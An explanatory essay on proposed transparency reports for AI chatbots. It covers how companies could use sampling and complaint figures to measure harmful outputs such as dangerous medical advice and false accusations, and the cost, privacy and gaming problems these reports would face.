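Incident reports cover exceptional events, so the public would need regular figures to learn how often a chatbot gives ordinary users bad advice or defames someone. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose that AI companies publish transparency reports like those of social media companies. They consider this more urgent for chatbots because researchers can see much of what people post on social media but not their private conversations with AI.

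For each type of harmful output, a company would define the harm, explain how it detects it, report how often users encountered it, and describe its safeguards and how well they work. If the output resulted from someone breaking the terms of use, the company would also explain how it enforces those terms. The reports would cover people using AI to harm others, users relying on false information, and harmful content that nobody asked for.

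Companies could use a random sample of conversations to estimate how often their systems give dangerous advice. Suppose a company checks 1,000 randomly chosen conversations about medicines and finds dangerous advice in 20. The sample rate is 2%, and given sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. Software can select the conversations about medicines, and a medical expert can then judge the answers.

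Sampling works less well for rare harms. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a false accusation against a real person, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. Software could first look for conversations that mention living people, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but reviewers would often not know whether an accusation was true. Complaints therefore remain important evidence, because the person accused usually knows.

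### Figures for judging a reporting channel

The essay mainly concerns harmful outputs. Outsiders would need different figures to judge how a company treats the people who report those outputs.

| Figure | What it would help show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, by product and type of harm | What people complain about | A hidden reporting button produces a low number |
| Time to a first reply and to a decision | Whether people have to wait | Automatic replies make the company look fast |
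| Share upheld | How often the company accepts that something went wrong | The company judges its own outputs |
| Fixes made, and the time each took | Whether reports lead to repairs | A filter for one phrase may count as a fix |
| Repeat failures | Whether the repairs last | The company may record an old fault as a new one |

An average response time can hide delays in handling the most serious complaints. If a company takes one day to close each of 90 complaints about tone and 60 days to close each of 10 complaints about dangerous advice, its median response time is one day. Publishing response times separately for serious complaints would reveal the delay.

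As with bank complaints, outsiders would also need to know the number of users. If a company receives few reports per user, the share of reports upheld and the results of random sampling would help outsiders judge whether its product is safe or its reporting form is hard to find.

### What companies publish now

Companies already publish some related numbers. Anthropic has released counts of the accounts it bans and of users' appeals against those bans, and OpenAI has published how many reports of child sexual abuse material it sends to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These figures describe how the companies police their users, but don't show how many people complained about the companies' own models or what happened to those complaints. No major chatbot developer appears to publish all five figures in the table. The quarterly results that X agreed to give Ofcom come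 closer because they cover how fast X reviews user reports, but they concern illegal posts on a social network.

Companies' record on past promises suggests that voluntary publication would be uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on safety promises they had made to the US government, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies got no credit for unpublished work, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than inaction. Outsiders can't tell which, and the government had set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish evidence of what they have done for each commitment, for instance after six months.

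### Cost, privacy and gaming

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to resist for several reasons. Medical and legal experts are expensive, and a company would need reviewers for many languages and cultures. Bad figures could harm its reputation or help people sue it, and data on how people use its products could help competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies now leave the public to bear the harm their outputs cause, and that more competition would benefit consumers. The cost objection is more persuasive for small companies. A rule could start with the largest chatbots, which already employ moderators and have enough users for the figures to be meaningful.

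Privacy is a more difficult problem because someone has to read the sampled conversations, which may concern illnesses or crimes, and most of the users will never have complained. A company could remove names before review, but details in the text may still identify a person. Published counts can also identify people. If a report lists one complaint about self-harm from a small town, neighbours may guess who made it. Combining small categories reduces that risk but loses some detail. Figures about the complaints process, such as response times, are easier to publish safely because compiling them does not require anyone to read additional conversations.

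Companies could also improve their figures without handling complaints any better, by making the form harder to find or closing difficult cases early. An outside auditor could check a random sample of closed complaints and submit a few test reports. A sample of 200 closed cases, for example, would let the auditor estimate the share of complaints wrongly rejected to within about 7 percentage points. This would be cheap for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the company would have to let the auditor choose the cases.
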